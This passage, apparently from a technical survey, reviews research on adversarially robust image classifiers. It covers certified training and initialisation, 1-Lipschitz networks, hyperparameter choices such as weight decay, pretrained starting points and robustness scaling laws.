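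Initialisation schemes for standard training make the intervals explode, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, show. A unit with $n$ inputs adds up the widths of their intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Signals with random signs partly cancel, but widths are never negative, so they only add up. The ReLU halves the average width, and each layer therefore multiplies it by

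$$\frac n2\,\mathbb E|w| .$$

Under He initialisation, this factor is $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, which is about 13.5 for a layer with 576 inputs and 102 for one with 32,768. Earlier work on certified training used Xavier initialisation, which gives 6 and 45 for the same layers. Shi and colleagues instead draw Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

In a ReLU network without biases, scaling down the weights in this way shrinks the signal as much as the intervals. In the layer with 576 inputs, He initialisation preserves the signal's size but widens the intervals 13.5-fold. The new scheme divides both by 13.5, so the intervals keep their width but the signal shrinks. No more predictions can therefore be certified before training than under He initialisation, though the smaller weights do keep the loss from exploding. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that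 the weaker signal may harm early training.

The CIFAR-10 experiments, which allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and trained for 160 epochs, fit this analysis. They combined the new initialisation with batch normalisation after every layer and two penalties applied early in training, one on wide intervals and one on an imbalance between active and inactive units.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
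|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Yes | No | No | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 48.3% | 34.4% |

The figures are averages over five runs, and certified accuracy typically varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties, and it then added less than a point. Batch normalisation made a larger difference, and it also rescales each layer's output, which cancels most of the effect of the weights' initial scale. After one epoch, the intervals were much narrower with the new initialisation, but most of this advantage was gone a few epochs later.

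Batch normalisation also reduces the number of dead units, which are ReLU units that are off under every allowed perturbation. A dead unit has an output interval of width zero, so IBP training favours such units, much as adversarial training with a large budget does. With the other two changes in place, batch normalisation lowered the share of dead units from 91% to 76%.

The main benefit of the three changes was speed. Earlier methods trained for 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and used hundreds of them to raise the budget from zero. Shi and colleagues describe that long warm-up as an inefficient way to find a better initialisation. Their best run reached 35.0% certified accuracy in 160 epochs, compared with 33.4% for the best earlier result on similar networks.

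### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Hu and colleagues compare their networks with earlier 1-Lipschitz designs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy for three ℓ2 budgets.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
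| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting and counter it with generated training images. The Lipschitz limit holds at every input, but nothing guarantees that the gaps between logits are as large on new images as on the training set.

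Adversarial training still gives higher figures under an ℓ2 attack. Rice and colleagues measured 71.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 128/255, while the networks in the table reach at most 55.8% certified accuracy at the smaller budget of 108/255. Part of this gap may be a real difference in robustness, but part arises because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound. Attacking the 1-Lipschitz networks would show how much of the gap is real.

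Under ℓ∞ attacks, the cost depends heavily on the dataset:

| Data and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% (under attack) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Shi and colleagues, best run | 48.9% | 35.0% (certified) |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Liu and colleagues, PGD with a rising budget | 98.9% | 83.0% (under attack) |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Shi and colleagues, best run | 97.8% | 89.2% (certified) |

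The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 38 points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point on MNIST. On MNIST, the certified accuracy is higher than Liu and colleagues' accuracy under attack, although the networks differ. The ℓ2 certificates in the earlier table cannot replace the ℓ∞ guarantee on CIFAR-10, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about four times the largest budget in that table.

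On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained for a budget of 1 instead, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% over ordinary convolutions. A PGD attack adds far more than that to each update, but 1-Lipschitz networks may need to be much larger.

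### Does the limit exclude good classifiers?

In principle, the Lipschitz limit does not rule out any decision boundary, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this kind often underfit even CIFAR-100. Dividing all the logits by $K$ turns a $K$-Lipschitz network into a 1-Lipschitz one with the same predictions. With two classes, a classifier could output the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues note that its certificate would equal the size of the smallest successful attack.

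1-Lipschitz networks can also represent such functions. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that certain 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired, but training may not find these approximations. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an activation function that lets these networks represent more functions, but cautions that this does not necessarily raise certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues' gains from larger networks and more data suggest that much of the loss of accuracy comes from current designs and training methods.

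### Combining certificates with adversarial training

For a linear classifier with two classes, training against attacks and training with a Lipschitz certificate are the same, because the worst ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by exactly as much as the Lipschitz constant allows. In a deep network, the attack may miss the worst perturbation and the certificate may overestimate its effect, so combining the two could in principle correct some of each method's errors.

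Shi and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for two earlier methods that combined certified and adversarial training. Balunovic and Vechev (2020) reached 51.7% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues (2018) reached 49.5% and 31.6%. Shi and colleagues' best run, which used no adversarial training, had slightly lower clean accuracy (48.9%) but higher certified accuracy (35.0%). These figures do not isolate the effect of adding adversarial examples, because the methods also differed in other ways. For example, Balunovic and Vechev trained their network one layer at a time. Isolating the effect would require training the same network on the same schedule with and without adversarial examples.

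## How do practitioners choose starting points and settings?

Practitioners training a robust network have to choose a learning rate, a weight decay, a batch size and starting weights, and no proof gives values for them. Several studies have varied these choices systematically, so we can check which ones matter and how far a good choice carries over to other data.

### Two settings on two datasets

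In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the perturbation budget used in training and the share of each batch replaced with adversarial examples. They trained networks with 50 combinations of these settings on each of MNIST and SVHN, ten times per combination, and tested every network with PGD at a fixed budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. The best combinations differed between the datasets, and robust accuracy on SVHN had several separate peaks. They conclude that no single setting works everywhere.

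A program then searched the same range and got close to the best result in about 50 trials. The table gives the settings that a grid search found, with and without a cap on how much clean accuracy could fall.

| Data and network | Cap on lost clean accuracy | Share attacked | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | No | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
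| MNIST, small convolutional network | Yes | 49% | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN, 32-layer residual network | No | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN, 32-layer residual network | Yes | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the cap saved 15 points of clean accuracy and cost less than 2 points of robust accuracy.

Two datasets are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since the networks also differed. Duesterwald and colleagues think their networks were too small to withstand a strong attack on every training image. Rice and colleagues reached 61.0% on SVHN at nearly the same budget, 21 points above the best result of this search. Searching over two settings cannot make up for a poorly chosen network or poorly chosen fixed settings.

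### Ordinary defaults

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines settings that papers on robustness rarely discuss. Across 21 published methods for CIFAR-10, initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training runs from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001 in four of the methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

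Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a ten-step PGD attack.

| Setting | Change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Wide, 34 layers | 85.9% to 86.1% | 49.5% to 56.6% |
| Batch size, same learning rate | 128 to 512 | Wide, 34 layers | 86.1% to 86.3% | 56.6% to 50.2% |
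| Batch size, learning rate raised in proportion | 128 to 512 | Wide, 34 layers | 86.1% to 86.5% | 56.6% to 55.5% |
| Label smoothing (target probability slightly below 1) | None to 0.2 | Wide, 34 layers | 86.1% to 86.1% | 56.6% to 57.3% |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum to Adam | 18 layers | 82.5% to 83.2% | 53.6% to 48.9% |
| Activation | ReLU to a smooth version (Softplus) | 18 layers | 82.5% to 82.8% | 53.6% to 54.3% |
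| Perturbation budget | Constant to rising over 20 epochs | 18 layers | 82.5% to 82.8% | 53.6% to 53.6% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than a point in every row, so someone who tuned these settings only on clean images could not have noticed that robust accuracy had changed by seven points.

The weight-decay effect is also large enough to cast doubt on many published comparisons, because a new method that beats an old one by 2 points may simply have a better weight decay. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Pang and colleagues raised its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, which added 2 to 4 points under AutoAttack and put TRADES ahead of the previous best results.

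It is less clear why weight decay matters so much. With smaller values, the networks learned faster, but robust overfitting began earlier. Melamed and colleagues showed that weight decay also removes what is left of the initial weights, but this probably doesn't explain a seven-point gap. Pang and colleagues trained for about 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. With the usual momentum, which carries most of each update into the next, even a weight decay of 0.0001 would shrink any weights that receive no gradient to about 2% of their initial size. At 0.0005, they would practically vanish.

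Some of the smaller effects in the table could be due to chance. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 scored 46.95% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points across three random seeds. The gains from label smoothing and the smooth activation are barely larger than that standard deviation, while the effect of weight decay is about ten times its size.

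Certified accuracy can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. It cites a standard deviation of 0.1% for clean accuracy on ImageNet. A certificate gives only a lower bound on robustness, so part of this variation may come from how tight the bound is for each network. A seed usually changes more than the starting weights, so neither this result nor Goodfellow and colleagues' five runs isolate the effect of those weights.

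### Changing only the images

Robust accuracy can also change a great deal when the network and the settings stay the same and only the images change. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, pushed every pixel $x$ of the CIFAR-10 images towards black or white with the formula

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

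At $p=2$ the image is unchanged. At $p=16$, grey levels of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91, but people can still recognise the objects. For each value of $p$, Ding and colleagues trained and tested new networks on images changed with that value.

With standard training, clean accuracy hardly changed up to $p=16$. With adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At $p=1$, which pulls pixels towards grey, robust accuracy was 33.0%. The transformation does not defend ordinary photographs, because an attacker would perturb the photograph before the transformation, which would then enlarge the perturbation too.

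An invertible transformation cannot lower the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo it first, but it can lower the best possible robust accuracy. Suppose that all pixel values are random and that the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then change the correct answer for only 6% of images. If the label instead depends on the average of all 3,072 pixels, Ding and colleagues' bound implies that the same attacker succeeds on more than 91%. They note that an invertible transformation can turn the first problem into the second.

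They could not explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. An attacker has less room to change pixels near black or white, because values cannot go below 0 or above 1, but lifting that restriction did not remove the differences. Greater distance between the classes doesn't fully account for them either. Ding and colleagues made versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes, and the attack left 91.3% of predictions unchanged on a smoothed version and 98.6% on a version with only two grey levels. Thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST networks would be consistent with this result, since they suit images with two grey levels.

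Brightness alone also affected robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Settings that work on one set of photographs may therefore need retuning for photographs taken in different light, even of the same objects.

### Pretrained starts

Practitioners' most deliberate choice about initial weights is usually which pretrained network to start from. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a wide residual network on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, then adversarially trained it for just five more epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% from random weights, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about 1 point, so the gain did not come merely from learning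 the same objects in advance. Pretraining without an attack gave little robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the gain from pretraining looks smaller today. The 45.8% baseline came from a long run with a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues later reached 56.6% from random weights by stopping early and using a weight decay of 0.0005. Their network and attack were slightly different, but much of pretraining's apparent benefit may have come from avoiding robust overfitting, which has little time to develop in five epochs.

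Hua et al. studied the choice of starting weights for two vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. For each network, they used one version pretrained on ImageNet with standard training and another pretrained with adversarial training. They then trained both versions adversarially on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used six training methods. Full fine-tuning updated all the weights, while the other five methods froze most or all of the pretrained weights and trained only a small number of parameters, such as the biases or the linear head, the last layer that turns features into class scores.

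The robust starting point did better in every combination. With the standard starting point, none of the five methods that need fewer resources got above 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and training only the head gave less than 5% on either dataset. CLIP, which was trained on far more images, was no better a starting point than the standard ImageNet model.

A likely reason is that small perturbations strongly change the features of a standard network. If those features are frozen, adversarial training can only combine them differently. Full fine-tuning can change the features. It was the best of the six methods when starting from a standard network, but it did better when starting from a robust one. Allen-Zhu and Li's result on lazy training concerns a similar limitation, with random features instead of pretrained ones.

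### The new last layer

A new task has new classes, so even a pretrained network needs a new linear head, which usually starts with random weights. Hua et al. instead train the head adversarially first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tune the network from there. The table gives the robust accuracy they report for one of the transformers under ten-step PGD, with every run starting from a robustly pretrained network.

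| Dataset | Head only | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Caltech256 | 54.5% | 49.1% | 55.4% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 24.6% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.5% | 24.8% | 45.6% |

The trained head raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points, averaged over four fine-tuning methods and all five datasets. Hua et al. argue that this head preserves robust features that fine-tuning would otherwise distort.

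Two-thirds of the improvement in full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs. There, the result is almost the same as training the head alone, with clean accuracy of 91.55% in both cases. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may have been trained on many of them. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 2.6 points, and with some of the methods that need less compute, the trained head made the network less robust on CUB200.

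Hua et al. also found a way to predict, with little computation, when training only the head will work. They compared this method with full fine-tuning across 51 models, and its relative robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with its relative clean accuracy after standard training. A practitioner can therefore start by comparing the two methods under standard training, without generating any attacks.

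For cases where no robust pretrained model is available, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes a schedule for the perturbation budget, much as Liu and colleagues did for random starts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) warns that lessons from random starts may not apply to pretrained ones, and tunes the settings separately for each configuration it compares. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still leaves open whether practitioners can choose a robust pretrained model without knowing the distribution and size of the new data.

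A public pretrained model also gives attackers information. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests 20,000 combinations of models, datasets, fine-tuning methods and attacks, including an attack on fine-tuned networks that needs access only to the pretrained network they share. Robust accuracy under PGD does not measure this risk, because the attacker in a PGD test already knows every weight.

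### Predicting robustness from scale

Scaling laws offer a different kind of guidance. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a network's performance from its size and its training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, they fitted the loss

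$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

where $F$ measures how far the generated images are from real ones and is zero for perfect images. The loss is that of TRADES, so it combines clean and attacked inputs. Robust accuracy is roughly $1.26-0.75L$.

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, the formula reduces to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula gives a robust accuracy between 73% and 74% for this network and training set. By the same formula, network size accounts for about 4 of the 16 points between this result and 90%, the number of images for about 6, and their quality for another 6. Doubling the network would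 add only about 0.7 points.

The previous best method reached 70.7% with a network of 267 million parameters. According to the scaling laws, the same computation was better used on a smaller network and more images, and a network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.6%. But reaching 90% by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, several hundred million times as many as the best run.

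Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark, because some of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Three members of the research team looked at the attacked images that fooled the best network. If we assume they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from the team itself are a small sample, though, and the match with the ceiling could be a coincidence.

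*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the 2024 network as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in that category, all published between 2018 and 2024.

A formula fitted to data doesn't explain why a trend occurs, so it may not hold outside the range of the data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many image models against random perturbations, masks and other corruptions, which are weaker than worst-case attacks. The success rate of these attacks fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, and it can't become negative, so the trend must level off by then.

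Adversarial training may make robustness easier to predict. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studies models that search for relevant texts, and finds that their robustness follows a scaling law closely after adversarial training but poorly without it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to reduce an attack's success rate on language models to 10%. It uses pretrained Pythia models of different sizes as spam classifiers. Larger models needed less computation relative to their pretraining, but not necessarily less in total, because pretraining a larger model takes more computation. When training used a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model reached the target, just as image networks trained with FGSM fail against PGD.

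### How much of it is trial and error?

Practitioners tune both standard and adversarial training by experiment, but robust accuracy depends more on the settings, and each adversarial trial takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the network on a batch. A standard training step takes about 3. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, the attack takes 21 and the weight update takes 6, for a total of 27, or nine times as much. A search with 50 trials therefore needs about as much computation as 450 standard runs of the same length. Measuring robustness also takes a lot of computation, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* evaluates it on only a quarter of the test images.

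Theory narrows the search. It favours wide networks over deep, narrow ones, and residual connections over plain layers. Pang and colleagues also recommend residual connections, based on their experiments. Theory also suggests raising the budget gradually when training at the full budget stalls. The gradual start made no difference in Pang and colleagues' test, as we would expect, because an 18-layer residual network at 8/255 trains without it. Their recommended weight decay also helped in TRADES and in two faster forms of adversarial training, so practitioners working on CIFAR-10 have a starting point.

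The claim is more accurate for numerical values. No theory gives the best weight decay, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by search, even though they used their scaling laws to choose the network's size. Practitioners also rely on experiments to choose a pretrained model, apart from the general rule that a robust one is better.

There has been little trial and error with random starting weights. Duesterwald et al., Pang et al. and Bartoldson et al. did not compare different scales or distributions of the initial weights. Shaeiri et al. tried other random initialisations, but only to get training to work at very large perturbation budgets, and found little difference. It therefore remains untested whether a scale designed for standard training, such as He initialisation, also works well for adversarial training at ordinary budgets. Testing ten initial scales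 with three seeds each would take 30 networks per dataset, whereas Duesterwald et al. trained 500 per dataset to map two settings.
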